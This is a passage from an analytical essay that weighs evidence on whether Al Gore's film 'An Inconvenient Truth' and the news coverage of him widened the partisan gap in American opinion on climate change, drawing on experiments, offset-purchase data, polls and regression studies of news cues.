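Beattie and colleagues (2011), in *An inconvenient truth?*, ran an experiment in which they played informative and emotional clips from Gore's film to people in Britain, then measured their mood and their attitudes on five scales. The clips made people less happy and less calm, but also more motivated to do something about climate change, more confident that they could, and less inclined to think it was out of their control. Some earlier research had suggested that information about global warming could backfire, because better-informed people felt less responsible for the problem and less concerned about it, but that research only compared people who already differed in how much they knew.

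This is good evidence that the material itself can persuade, but weaker evidence that it can persuade Republicans, because Gore belonged to no British party and the British viewers could never have voted against him.

*“An Inconvenient Truth” Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports two studies, one of ordinary moviegoers and one of students. Watching the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to cut their own emissions. Nolan followed up with the students a month later and found that willingness straight after the film did not necessarily lead to action.

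Howell's British filmgoers also changed only briefly. They felt more motivated to act straight after *The Age of Stupid*, but the effect had gone when she asked again 10 to 14 weeks later. The share who were "very concerned" went from 82 per cent to 83 and back to 82. Yet when she asked them directly, 83 per cent said the film had made them more concerned. Most had already chosen the highest answer on the scale, so they could not show an increase.

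The same problem limits how much Gore's film could change poll results. A Democrat who already believed that warming had begun might leave the cinema far more alarmed but would still give Gallup the same answer, so only viewers who changed their answer could widen the gap.

### Carbon offsets near the cinemas

Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets. People who buy offsets pay towards projects such as renewable energy or tree planting to compensate for their own emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit seller, gave him its records of 12,902 purchases from March 2006 to March 2008, with the date, the amount and the buyer's zip code. The average purchase was about $100, and most covered one year of emissions.

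He divided the zip codes into those within 10 miles of a showing and those further away, then compared how offset purchases changed in the two groups over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Measuring changes in purchases allowed for the fact that people near the cinemas were richer and better educated and bought more offsets anyway. Comparing those changes with the changes further away allowed for the growing popularity of offsets everywhere.

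In a normal month, the nearby areas together bought about 7.4 offsets for every one that the distant areas bought. In June and July 2006, when the film made 82 per cent of its US takings, the ratio rose by about 50 per cent, to about 11 to one. Anything that raised purchases by the same proportion across the country, such as general news about the climate, would have left the ratio unchanged.

The method works only if, without the film, purchases in the two groups would have changed in proportion. Jacobsen found that they had followed similar trends before the film opened and again after it left cinemas. The increase also seemed larger within 5 miles of a showing than between 5 and 10 miles away. Some other event could explain the result only if it affected the areas near these cinemas in the same two months and then stopped.

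By October 2006 the effect had almost disappeared. Purchases near the cinemas did not fall below normal in the following months, so people had not just bought offsets sooner than they would have anyway. But purchases did not rise again in June and July 2007, when the first year's offsets ran out, and Jacobsen concluded that the people who had bought them because of the film did not renew. Carbonfund sent no renewal reminders, so some of them may have forgotten rather than lost interest.

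The numbers were also small. Jacobsen estimated that the film led to 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund. If every other seller had the same percentage increase, the national total would be about 7,280, or roughly one for every 500 cinema tickets.

Jacobsen's study comes closest to a result by party, since the main findings of Nolan and of Beattie's team are for viewers as a whole. He tested whether the film had less effect on offset purchases in conservative areas. The estimated effect was 3.5 percentage points larger where the liberal vote was 5 points lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The people buying offsets in a conservative county may also have been its Democrats. And offset purchases are a poor measure of backlash, because Republicans whom Gore annoyed probably weren't buying any to begin with. An experiment in which researchers replaced Gore in a clip from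 the film tests his effect more directly.

### How many people saw it

Jacobsen divided the film's US takings of $24 million by the average 2006 ticket price, $6.55, and got about 3.7 million viewers. The United States had roughly 225 million adults at the time, so even if every ticket went to a different adult, about 1.6 per cent of them saw the film in a cinema.

A poll about another documentary suggests a higher figure. Michael Moore's *Sicko*, a 2007 film about American health care, took in almost the same amount as Gore's film, $24.5 million by Search's figures. KFF's *Michael Moore's "Sicko"* (2007), a survey of 1,500 adults by a health policy foundation, found that 4 per cent said they had watched it. Some may have misremembered or seen it without buying a ticket, but 4 per cent, or 9 million adults, is a reasonable, if generous, estimate for Gore's film too.

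The table shows how much this many people would widen the national gap on "already begun" under three assumptions. In the survey by Maibach and colleagues, 38 per cent of adults were Democrats and 27 per cent were Republicans, or about 85 million and 61 million people.

| Who watched, and how they changed | Growth in gap with 3.7 million viewers | Growth in gap with 9 million viewers |
|---|---|---|
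| All were Republicans who had believed that warming had begun, and all stopped believing it | 6 points | 15 points |
| All were Democrats who had not believed it, and all became convinced | 4 points | 11 points |
| 75 per cent were Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans; every doubting Democrat became convinced and every believing Republican stopped believing | 1 point | 3 points |

The first two rows are mathematical limits that no real audience could have reached. The third row uses a guess at the audience's party mix, based on Leiserowitz's description, and assumes that viewers started with the same views as the rest of their party in Gallup's March 2006 poll. It still greatly overstates the film's effect, because Democrats who bought tickets were probably already more convinced than other Democrats, and no film changes every mind that could be changed. The actual gap grew by 9 points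 between March 2006 and March 2008, so ticket buyers can account for only a small part of that growth.

Many more people may have watched at home. The DVD came out nationwide on 21 November 2006, so Jacobsen had no areas without it to use as a comparison. To produce all 9 points under the assumptions in the third row, the film would have needed about 27 million adult viewers. If it changed the minds of one in five of the people who could have changed, a more believable but still high rate, it would have needed about 134 million, or 60 per cent of all adults. The timing also doesn't fit, because the gap had still not widened in March 2007, almost four months after the DVD came out.

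Some people saw the film at school. *Calling All Science Teachers* (2007), a post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, recommended the film and noted that some countries had already made it required viewing. Many British schools also showed it. Showings abroad could not affect American polls, and Gallup's figures for 2007 and 2008 would not have included American pupils under 18, because Gallup interviews only adults.

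Jacobsen cites Pew polls in which the share of Americans who blamed human activity for warming rose from 41 to 50 per cent between June and July 2006, and thinks the film plausibly caused some of the rise. But 9 per cent of adults is about 20 million people, more than five times the number of tickets sold. The rise may also have been partly noise. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reports a rise of only 3 percentage points on a similar question between March 2006 and March 2007. The share who worried "a great deal" about warming rose by 5 points in that year, but it had already risen by 10 over the previous two years.

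A small audience can have a large influence if some of its members go on to persuade others. John Cook wrote in The Conversation that he had given little thought to climate change before he saw the film. It led him to argue with relatives who rejected the science, then to found the website Skeptical Science and make a career in climate communication. He knew of many other climate communicators who had started the same way.

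Far more people knew about the film than had seen it. In August 2007, KFF found that 61 per cent of American adults were aware of it, or about 37 adults for every ticket sold. If Gore did much to widen the national gap, it was mainly through people who had never watched his film but had heard about him from the news, politicians or each other.

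## How news coverage tied climate change to Gore

News coverage can link an issue to one politician, even for people who have never seen his film. If reports about melting glaciers and new climate laws keep featuring him, people start to connect climate change with him, and those who already have strong feelings about him can quickly react to the issue based on those feelings.

*Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) explains such shortcuts with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. People weigh an argument on its merits when they care about the subject and can follow the reasoning. Otherwise they judge it by simpler features, such as who is making it or how it makes them feel. This is what usually happens with climate science.

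Guber describes climate change as a "hard" issue that became "easy" for many people. A hard issue seems to require technical knowledge, while an easy one prompts a familiar, almost automatic reaction. Few voters could estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but most already had an opinion of Al Gore from the 2000 election.

### How often Gore appeared

Merkley and Stecula studied climate coverage since the 1980s in high-circulation newspapers such as the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, on the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC, and on Fox News, a cable channel with a largely conservative audience. Merkley and Stecula published an academic article on the subject in 2018, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*, and gave these figures for Gore in The Conversation:

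| Percentage of climate stories that featured | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Gore, on Fox News | 48 | 57 |
| Gore, on network broadcasts | 16 | 23 |
| Gore, in newspapers | 13 | 17 |
| *An Inconvenient Truth*, on Fox News | 28 | 17 |
| Senator Jim Inhofe, on Fox News | 0 | 1 |

Inhofe was a leading Republican sceptic and chaired the Senate's environment committee until January 2007, but he hardly appeared in Fox's climate stories. The share of those stories that featured Gore rose in 2007, while the share that mentioned the film fell. At least 20 per cent of the channel's climate stories featured Gore without mentioning the film in 2006, and at least 40 per cent did so in 2007.

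Merkley and Stecula wrote that anyone who followed climate news in those years was exposed to Gore and his message. Only 17 per cent of newspaper climate stories featured him, but people read more than one story. If he turned up at random, someone who read ten would have an 84 per cent chance of coming across him at least once. A Fox viewer would have about the same chance after two stories. In practice, stories about Gore probably bunched around events such as his awards, so an occasional reader's chance may have been lower.

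Stecula and Merkley (2019) note in *Framing Climate Change* that climate change gained **salience** only after 2006. Salience is how much attention an issue gets, usually measured by the number of news stories about it. So Gore's share of climate coverage was growing while the total also grew.

These figures measure exposure, not persuasion. A Republican who had disliked Gore since 2000 could have heard his name on Fox every week without changing her mind about the climate. The figures also don't show what people on air said about him. Big Think's *Only 24% of Republicans Believe Gore Deserves Nobel* describes how Fox covered Gore's Nobel Prize in October 2007. Bill Kristol, editor of the conservative *Weekly Standard*, accused Gore of "bloviating" about the climate while people died in Iraq and Burma. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the prize the "Kentucky Derby of the left". A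 Fox host interviewed a newspaper editor who thought General Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, deserved the prize more.

A Republican watching these programmes learned that a prominent Democrat wanted action on climate change, which is an out-party cue, and that commentators on her own side held him in contempt. If she became more sceptical, either could be the reason. Inhofe's absence from Fox therefore does not mean that its viewers heard only from Democrats, and the 57 per cent includes attacks on Gore as well as his own message.

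### What Republicans were saying

As climate coverage grew, politicians of both parties appeared in it more often. Merkley and Stecula found that Democrats' messages outnumbered Republicans' and consistently favoured action. Republican messages were ambiguous until Obama's presidency, and only a small fraction explicitly denied the scientific consensus. According to Stecuła and colleagues, Republican scepticism became clearer in 2009 with the rise of the Tea Party, a populist movement within the party.

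On this account, a Republican voter looking for guidance in 2007 could not get a clear answer from her own party, because Inhofe dismissed the danger and McCain favoured action. But she could easily see where Democrats stood and move away from their position, as Merkley and Stecula suggest many Republicans did.

Stecula and Merkley's 2019 study found that between 1988 and 2014, the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post* and Associated Press came to put less emphasis on scientific uncertainty and the economic harm of climate policy, and more on the dangers of warming and the economic benefits of acting. Republicans became more sceptical as this coverage became more favourable to climate action, so its content probably didn't cause their scepticism. They might have been reacting to the people who appeared in it, which gives some support to a messenger effect, but they might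 also have been getting their news elsewhere.

In an essay featured in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula went further and said there was relatively little evidence that the campaign against climate science had directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. George Marshall, founder of Climate Outreach, replied that messages from the two sides are never equivalent, because a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist who adds a caveat to every sentence. If he is right, a few sceptical messages could have more influence than a larger number of supportive ones, and counting messages would not detect this.

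The sociologist Rachel Wetts found evidence that newspapers did carry sceptics' messages. She collected over 1,700 press releases about climate change from businesses, scientific bodies and campaign groups, then used plagiarism-detection software to find which ones three national newspapers had drawn on between 1985 and 2014. According to DeSmog's *Mainstream News Prioritises Big Business and Opponents of Climate Action* (2020), the papers picked up 14 per cent of the releases that opposed climate action, a higher share than of those that supported it. Courthouse News reports that business coalitions and trade groups got coverage for about 16 per cent of their releases, compared with 2.9 per cent for groups that approached the issue through science and technology.

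Both sets of findings can be true, because Wetts measured how often each kind of group's press releases got coverage, while Merkley and Stecula measured what appeared in the news. Supporters of action could fail more often and still get more coverage if they sent out many more releases. Wetts also studied organisations, whereas the figures for Gore and Inhofe are about politicians. But her results count against the claim that the sceptics' campaign hardly reached the public.

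### Why the coverage centred on Gore

Gore wanted the attention, and the film was meant to reach a much larger audience than his slide show could. The film's Academy Award in February 2007 and the Nobel Prize that October gave reporters new reasons to write about him.

Journalists also had their own reasons to choose Gore. Stecula and Merkley point out that reporters rely on sources who are easy to find and regard controversy as newsworthy. Gore, a former vice president who might run again, offered both. He shared the Nobel Prize with the IPCC, a scientific body, but he made a much better story, and some of the coverage was about the next presidential election. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nobel Prize energizes 'Gore for '08' movement* discussed Hillary Clinton's record on the Iraq war and whether she could win a general election, though it said Gore was trying to keep his message "above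 politics". Gallup also asked people that weekend whether they wanted him to run for president.

Many opponents of climate action argued with Gore rather than with scientists. On the day the film opened, a two-minute cartoon called *Al Gore's Penguin Army* appeared on YouTube. It looked like an amateur's work, but the *Wall Street Journal* traced its maker to a computer registered to DCI Group, a Republican-led lobbying firm whose clients included ExxonMobil and General Motors. In April 2007 the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, released its own film, which copied Gore's lecture format and disputed his claims point by point. The conservative magazine *National Review* had a blog called "Planet Gore".

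Critics also targeted Gore outside the United States, where his party does not contest elections. Stecuła and colleagues describe a Brazilian newspaper article from May 2007 in which the writer Olavo de Carvalho attacked Gore's film, called global warming a hoax and linked it to "leftist activism" in international organisations. The article is one of the earliest examples of climate misinformation in Brazil's national press.

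Fox featured Gore at roughly three times the rate of the newspapers and networks, even though his own publicity and reporters' habits should have affected every news outlet. The most likely explanation is that Fox's hosts and guests wanted to talk about him, often to criticise him. The format could explain part of the difference, because long studio discussions leave more room for famous names than short news reports do, but Fox hardly featured Inhofe in the same format.

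### The electricity bill

*An Inconvenient Truth* won its Academy Award on 25 February 2007. The next day the Tennessee Center for Policy Research, a free-market think tank in Nashville, published *Al Gore's Personal Energy Use Is His Own "Inconvenient Truth"* (2007). The centre reported that Gore's Nashville mansion had used nearly 221,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2006, more than 20 times the average American household's 10,656, and said that he deserved "a gold statue for hypocrisy". Gore's film urged people to save electricity at home, which left his own use open to criticism.

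The centre also claimed that his consumption had gone up since the film came out. Its figures, which the fact-checking site Snopes reproduces, show an increase from 16,200 kilowatt-hours a month in 2005 to 18,400 in 2006. But the film opened almost halfway through 2006, so annual averages cannot show that the increase came after its release.

According to the political blogger Steve Benen, the story soon reached the inboxes of leading conservatives and the Drudge Report, a news website with a large conservative readership. ABC News covered it, and by Wednesday The Washington Times, a national conservative newspaper, had run it in *Gore's utility bills* (2007), with ABC as the source.

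Gore's side replied that the house was also his office, that he paid extra for electricity from renewable sources and that he bought carbon credits to offset his emissions. Whittaker (2007) made this case on the same Wednesday in *More Inconvenient Truths for the Right*, a post for the *Austin Chronicle*, and complained that the centre had ignored it. In 2008 the centre reported that the house had used 213,210 kilowatt-hours over the past year, slightly less than in 2006. Its president, Drew Johnson, called Gore "a hypocrite and a fraud", and Planet Gore passed the story on.

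The charge of hypocrisy did not cast doubt on climate science. If anything, it makes most sense if wasting electricity does harm. But the defence was also about Gore, so the argument kept attention on his character and his house whichever side won. Johnson thought the house mattered because Gore was, in his words, the "spokesman of choice for the global warming movement". Criticism of Gore's electricity use would have done less harm to a movement with several well-known speakers.

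A scientist in an ordinary house would have been harder to attack this way, but opponents could find other ways to attack scientists, as they did with the leaked emails in 2009. Replacing Gore with a climatologist would have changed the kind of attacks but might not have reduced their number.

### What Americans thought of Gore

Gallup has asked Americans about Gore since 1992. These are some of its readings from Gallup's report on the Nobel prize:

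| Poll | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2000, during the Florida dispute | 46 | 52 |
| June 2003 | 49 | 45 |
| June 2006, a month after the film opened | 48 | 45 |
| February 2007, before the Academy Award | 52 | 45 |
| Early March 2007, after the award | 55 | 39 |
| Mid-August 2007 | 50 | 42 |
| October 2007, after the Nobel prize | 58 | 37 |

Gallup found Gore no more unpopular just after the film opened than three years earlier. It did not ask about him in between, so his popularity could have changed and then returned to the same level, but nothing suggests that the film made him disliked. His awards later seem to have made him more popular for a time. CBS News found the same pattern, but with lower favourability ratings. After the Academy Award, 37 per cent of people viewed him favourably and 32 per cent unfavourably, the first positive balance since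 his 2000 concession. Opinion turned mixed to negative again within weeks, then improved to 43 per cent favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable after the Nobel prize.

After the Nobel prize, Gore's favourable rating rose among other people as well as Democrats. In Gallup's polls, it rose by 8 points among the whole public between August and October, and by 6 points among Democrats. Democrats are at most about half of the public, so they could account for only about 3 of the 8 points. Some of the rest may be due to chance, and most of it may have come from independents.

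Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say Gore deserved the prize. In Gallup's poll, 24 per cent of Republicans said he deserved it and 40 per cent said he did not. Among Democrats, 62 per cent said he deserved it, though Big Think gives this figure as 64, and 10 per cent said he did not. The 38-point partisan gap in Gallup's figures was wider than the gap in March 2007 or March 2008 on whether the effects of warming had begun.

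Still, many Republicans kept their opinion of Gore separate from their opinion of the science. In those two March polls, 46 and then 42 per cent of Republicans said warming had begun. Even if all of the 24 per cent who approved of Gore's prize also said this, about one Republican in five said warming had begun without agreeing that Gore deserved the award. More than a third of Republicans had no opinion about the prize, despite what Fox's commentators had said about it.

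Gore's critics were right that about half the country had already made up its mind about him. Big Think argued in 2007 that this limited what his campaign could achieve, because people interpreted his message through their existing opinions of him. Anyone choosing a presenter for a climate film in 2006 could have seen from his ratings that he was unpopular. But another leading Democrat might not have done much better. In polls that spring, close to half of registered voters said they would not consider voting for Gore, and 43 per cent said the same of Hillary Clinton, according to Gallup's review of his standing before the prize. A presenter from outside Democratic politics would have been more promising.

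Gore's climate campaign did not make him more unpopular with the public as a whole, so growing dislike of him is unlikely to explain why Republicans became more sceptical about climate change. If there was a backlash, it probably drew on the earlier dislike of him, as Republicans came across him more often in climate news after 2006.

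## What statistical studies of polls and news say about Gore's effect

If hearing about Gore and other Democrats in the news made Republicans more sceptical about climate change, their scepticism should have risen when there was more of this news and fallen when there was less. Two teams of researchers have looked for such patterns by comparing polls with news coverage quarter by quarter. One found that the public as a whole was more concerned about climate change when Gore's film was in the news. The other found that Republicans were more sceptical when a larger share of climate stories carried cues from Democrats. These results seem to conflict over whether Gore made scepticism worse, but both can be true.

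### How to combine many polls into one index

No polling company asked the same climate questions every three months, so both teams combined polls from several companies using a method that the political scientist James Stimson developed in the 1980s. Stimson (2017) explains in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* that pollsters keep changing their questions. His data on American policy opinion cover 154 questions and 65 years, but about two thirds of the question and year combinations have no data. Averaging the available polls would be misleading, because some questions are easier to agree with than others. If one company asks an easy question in spring and another asks a hard one in autumn, the average drops even if nobody has changed their mind.

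Stimson's method therefore compares results only from the same question. Suppose 60 per cent of people say in January that they worry about warming, and 66 per cent say so in July, a ratio of 1.1. Another company asks whether warming threatens people's way of life, and 40 per cent say yes in July and 36 per cent in October, a ratio of 0.9. Nobody asked the same question in January and October, but multiplying the ratios makes it possible to compare those months. If the index starts at 100 in January, it is 110 in July and 110 × 0.9 = 99 in October.

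In practice several questions link most pairs of dates, and the method averages their ratios. It works forwards from the first date and backwards from the last, then averages the two results, because using only one direction would give too much weight to the end it starts from. It also gives more weight to questions whose results rise and fall with those of the other questions.

McGann (2014) objected that Stimson's method does not start from an explicit model of how individuals answer questions, and offered an alternative that does. Krosnick was more concerned about the choice of questions. The index from Brulle's team combined about ten kinds of question, including how much people worried, how likely they thought they were to be affected personally, how serious the problem was for the country and whether the news exaggerated it. Krosnick told Romm that people think differently about risks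 to themselves and to the nation, so he was not sure what the index measured. Brulle replied that the index accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the answers, which suggests that answers to the different questions mostly moved together.

An index that combines several poll questions may miss a reaction to Gore, even if the answers to those questions mostly move together. In Gallup's polls, more Republicans said in 2008 than in 2006 that the news exaggerated global warming, but slightly more of them also worried about it a great deal. In a combined index, these two changes would partly cancel out.

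### Coverage of the film and public concern

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with measures of extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups and the behaviour of politicians. They also controlled for unemployment, economic output, oil prices and American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan.

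Attention to Gore's film was measured by how often the *New York Times* mentioned it, on the assumption that other news outlets covered it at about the same times. Public concern about climate change was higher in quarters with more mentions. If the two were unrelated and the model's assumptions held, a link this strong would occur by chance at most once in a thousand times. In their summary of the research, Brulle and Jenkins wrote that the film and Gore's awards "strongly, though briefly" raised concern over the following year.

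In a 2012 interview with the PBS programme *Frontline*, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle attributed this to the "media coverage pump" that followed the film rather than to the number of people who saw it in the cinema. The small cinema audience is consistent with his view.

Politicians had the largest effects in the study. Concern was higher when Democrats in Congress issued more statements in favour of climate action, and lower when Republicans voted against climate bills. Concern was also lower when unemployment or war deaths rose. A major scientific report was associated with a rise of about 2.5 points in the index, though the evidence for this was weaker. Extreme weather made no measurable difference. Together, these factors explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in concern.

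That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The team had about 20 measures to choose from and only 36 quarters to explain. Concern is also similar from one quarter to the next, so 36 quarters contain less information than 36 unrelated observations. The index mainly rose and fell once, peaking in 2007, and Krosnick warned that its smaller ups and downs could be due to chance. Anything else that peaked in 2007 would fit almost as well as coverage of the film, and the IPCC published its fourth assessment report that year.

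One common check is to add the previous quarter's level of concern to the calculation, to see whether coverage of the film explains anything that last quarter's opinion does not. Brulle and colleagues report in a note that when they did this, the film and every other factor lost statistical significance. They left this version out of their main results because the check can hide real effects when the factors follow trends, as theirs did. That is a fair reason, and the result does not show that the film had no effect, but the evidence for an effect does depend on a disputed choice of method. Better statistics cannot do much about this because the film came out only once.

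### Why this does not settle the partisan question

The study's index combines Democrats, Republicans and independents, so it cannot show whether their views diverged. Romm and Brulle nevertheless both thought the study showed that Gore had not polarised the public.

Gallup's figures show how an average can hide a growing partisan gap. Between March 2006 and March 2008, the gap between the parties on whether the effects of warming had begun grew by 9 points. Yet if we combine the two parties in the proportions that Maibach and colleagues found in 2008, overall agreement rose from about 60 to 62 per cent, so an index of the whole public would show a small gain for Gore's side.

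Nordhaus and Shellenberger's Breakthrough Institute was therefore right to answer Romm that the study made no particular claim about the film and polarisation. Brulle's own account of how people form opinions even gives Gore a part in the divide. In the *Frontline* interview, Brulle said that some people trust the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh and conclude that warming is a hoax, while others "believe Al Gore and know it's real". If so, Gore was a cue to Democrats from their own party, and could have widened the gap by persuading them, without any backlash among Republicans.

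The study does count against the stronger claim that Gore damaged public support for climate action overall. Public concern was higher when the film was in the news, but it should have been lower if the coverage had put off more people than it persuaded.

### Democratic cues and Republican scepticism

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula tried to explain scepticism rather than concern, and looked at Republicans separately. They combined 172 poll questions into quarterly measures of scepticism from 2001 to 2014, with an annual series going back to 1986. They used software to measure what share of newspaper stories about climate change contained cues from Democrats and what share contained cues from Republicans.

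They compared these measures with scepticism using a regression, a method that estimates how much one thing changes with another while holding other factors fixed. In simplified form, the equation is:

*S* = *a* + *bN* + *cD* + *dR* + other factors + *e*

*S* is the level of scepticism among Republicans in a given quarter. *N* is the number of climate articles, in hundreds. *D* is the share of articles with Democratic cues, in tens of percentage points, and *R* is the same for Republican cues. *a* is a fixed starting level, and *e* is the part of *S* that the equation doesn't explain. The values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the ones that fit the data best.

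The value of *c* was 0.3, meaning that over 54 quarters, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of stories with Democratic cues went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in Republican scepticism. A standard deviation measures how far scepticism typically was from its average. If scepticism followed a bell curve across the quarters, a rise of this size would take it from average to higher than in about 62 per cent of quarters. This is a modest effect, but the share of stories with Democratic cues could change by much more than 10 points over several years.

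When newspapers published 100 more articles about the climate in a quarter, Republicans' scepticism was 0.4 standard deviations lower (*b* = −0.4), so long as Democrats did not also take up a larger share of the coverage. This result gets less attention because it does not fit the idea of a backlash.

These results are still compatible with the finding by Brulle's team that statements by Democrats were associated with more concern. Such statements could have reassured Democrats and independents that climate action deserved support while putting off a smaller number of Republicans.

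### What came first

The regression alone cannot show whether Democratic cues made Republicans sceptical. Growing scepticism may prompt Democrats to speak up more by giving them more to argue against. George Marshall of Climate Outreach made a similar objection to Merkley and Stecula in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He agreed that politicians and the news media influence the public, but pointed out that they also respond to their voters and audiences, and to each other.

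Merkley and Stecula used Granger tests to examine whether Democratic cues came before changes in public scepticism or followed them. In a Granger test, the researcher first predicts this quarter's scepticism from scepticism in earlier quarters, then adds the share of Democratic cues in those earlier quarters. If the predictions improve by more than chance would explain, the cues help to predict scepticism. The researcher then runs the test in reverse, using scepticism to predict the cues. If the cues help to predict scepticism but not the reverse, Democrats were probably not just reacting to public opinion.

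Even a clear result would not prove that the cues caused the scepticism. A falling barometer helps to predict rain, but a change in the weather causes both. Something similar may have happened in 2009, when House Democrats pushed for a climate bill. According to Brulle and Jenkins, public concern rose briefly at the height of that push, then dropped when Republicans and conservatives campaigned against the Senate's version in the second half of the year. If Republican voters were following their own leaders, Democratic cues would still have come first, and a Granger test could make them look like the cause.

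Stimson's method can also blur the order of events. According to his *Documentation for the Dyad Ratios Algorithm*, the software smooths the index unless the user turns this off. Smoothing removes some of the random error in polls, but it makes each quarter's value depend partly on the quarters before and after it. A smoothed value for spring 2007 would partly reflect polls from that summer, so opinion could appear to change before the event that changed it.

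### What the numbers would mean for Gore

Gore may have affected both parts of Merkley and Stecula's equation. His film and awards gave newspapers more reasons to write about climate change, and more coverage was associated with less scepticism among Republicans. But the film and awards also put a Democrat in more of the stories, which was associated with more scepticism.

Suppose that Gore added 100 articles in a quarter and raised the share with Democratic cues by 10 points. The extra articles are associated with a fall of 0.4 standard deviations in Republican scepticism, and the higher share of cues with a rise of 0.3. Together, these changes would have left Republicans slightly less sceptical, by 0.1 standard deviations, than they would have been without his involvement.

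The result depends on how many of the extra articles featured Gore or another Democrat. The table below starts with a hypothetical quarter of 200 climate articles, 40 of which contain Democratic cues, and adds 100 articles.

| Extra articles with Democratic cues | Share of all articles with Democratic cues | Change in Republican scepticism (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 20% (no change) | −0.4 |
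| 50 of 100 | 30% (up 10 points) | −0.1 |
| 60 of 100 | 33% (up 13 points) | 0 |
| 100 of 100 | 47% (up 27 points) | +0.4 |

The first row could represent a climatologist who attracts as much coverage as Gore without adding party politics to it. The climatologist does better than the second row by 0.3 standard deviations, which is the messenger effect that claim (c) describes. But if the climatologist attracted no extra coverage, Republican scepticism would not change, and Gore would do slightly better.

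In the second row, the partisan gap could still widen if the extra coverage reduced scepticism more among Democrats than among Republicans.

In Merkley and Stecula's earlier count, Gore appeared in 17 per cent of newspaper climate stories in 2007. If each of those stories counted as a Democratic cue and none included another Democrat, removing him while keeping the number of stories the same would have lowered the Democratic share by 17 points. That corresponds to a fall of about 0.5 standard deviations in Republican scepticism. Gore's actual effect was probably smaller, since many of those stories would have quoted other Democrats.

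These results do not predict what would happen if Gore, or someone like him, gave more interviews. The coefficients describe how news and opinion moved together over 54 quarters, and Gore's film was prominent in only a few of them. The number of articles often rises because of events, such as a treaty conference or a scientific report, that could affect opinion directly. Adding −0.4 to +0.3 also assumes that, apart from the effect of his party, another article about Gore reduces scepticism as much as another article about melting ice, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

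### How well the second study stands up

The study covers 54 quarters, more than Brulle's, but that is still few for separating influences that often change together. Democratic cues, Republican cues, the economy and the presidency all changed around 2008 and 2009, when Republican opinion changed most. A regression can separate their effects only to the extent that they changed at different times.

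The news data came from only two newspapers, and many Republicans get their news elsewhere. Newspaper counts can still be useful if television and radio cover the same politicians at the same times, but they cannot measure how conservative broadcasters responded. One professional climate sceptic told Marshall that while environmentalists were writing reports and failed bills, his side was "all across conservative talk radio. Day and night." If hosts attacked Democrats whenever Democrats spoke about the climate, the effect of those attacks would appear in the regression as an effect of the Democrats' cues. The study by Brulle and colleagues has a similar limitation because it left out cable news, including Fox.

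Merkley and Stecula defended their emphasis on party leaders partly by noting that people who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25 per cent of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. Marshall replied that this is a lot of coverage for a position with so little scientific support. He thought oil companies and libertarian think tanks had done much to make climate denial possible, though they had not created it alone. But he agreed with Merkley and Stecula about his own side. Environmentalists, he wrote, had wrapped climate change in a story about ecological collapse, social justice and self-denial that appealed to their own supporters, and had shown little interest in understanding anyone else's concerns. That story would have put off some Republicans whoever told it, so the messenger was not the only problem.

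The timing is a more serious problem for using the study as evidence against Gore. The share of stories with Democratic cues began a sustained rise only in 2008, two years after the film's release. Most of the decade's growth in the partisan gap had already happened by then, so Democratic cues in these newspapers cannot explain much of it. They fit the next two years better, when Obama ran for president and took office, Democrats tried to pass a climate bill, and Republicans' belief in warming fell sharply.

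The study also gives a single estimate for Democrats as a group, which combines Gore with Obama and members of Congress. The software recognised cues by searching for words on a list, so Gore's contribution depends on what the list contained. If it contained only party names and current officeholders, the software would miss stories that called him only a film-maker or a Nobel laureate, and the study would provide little direct evidence about him. If the list included his name, the late rise in Democratic cues would suggest that his burst of publicity in 2006 and 2007 was smaller or shorter than what followed under Obama.

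The study gives reasonable support to the idea that Republicans reacted against Democrats in general, but much weaker support to claim (b), that Gore himself widened the gap after 2006.

### Do politicians drive the news?

Both studies treat news coverage as an influence on opinion, but politicians and events also influence coverage. Carmichael and Brulle examined this in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017) using structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked equations together. A senator's statement, for example, can affect opinion both directly and by generating news stories.

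A study using data from 2001 to 2013 found that news coverage had an important influence on public concern, but that the coverage itself depended largely on the economy and on cues from political leaders. Campaigning by environmental groups also affected concern, while giving the public scientific information did not. If this is right, a climate campaign cannot easily avoid party politics by concentrating on the news media, because politicians' actions largely determine how much coverage climate change gets. Gore was unusual because he could attract coverage without holding office.

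Such results are fragile. In the 2012 study, extreme weather had no effect on concern, but in the new study, which used a few more years of data and a different method, it did. Carmichael and Brulle warned that they still had too few observations for firm conclusions about cause and effect. The finding that political leaders matter is more reliable, since it appeared in both studies and in Merkley and Stecula's work, but all three cover nearly the same years of American history and so are not independent tests.

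### Attentive conservatives and other countries

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, avoided some of these problems by comparing people who follow the news closely with people who do not. Close followers hear more of what political leaders say, so if those messages make conservatives doubt climate change, the conservatives who follow the news most should doubt it most.

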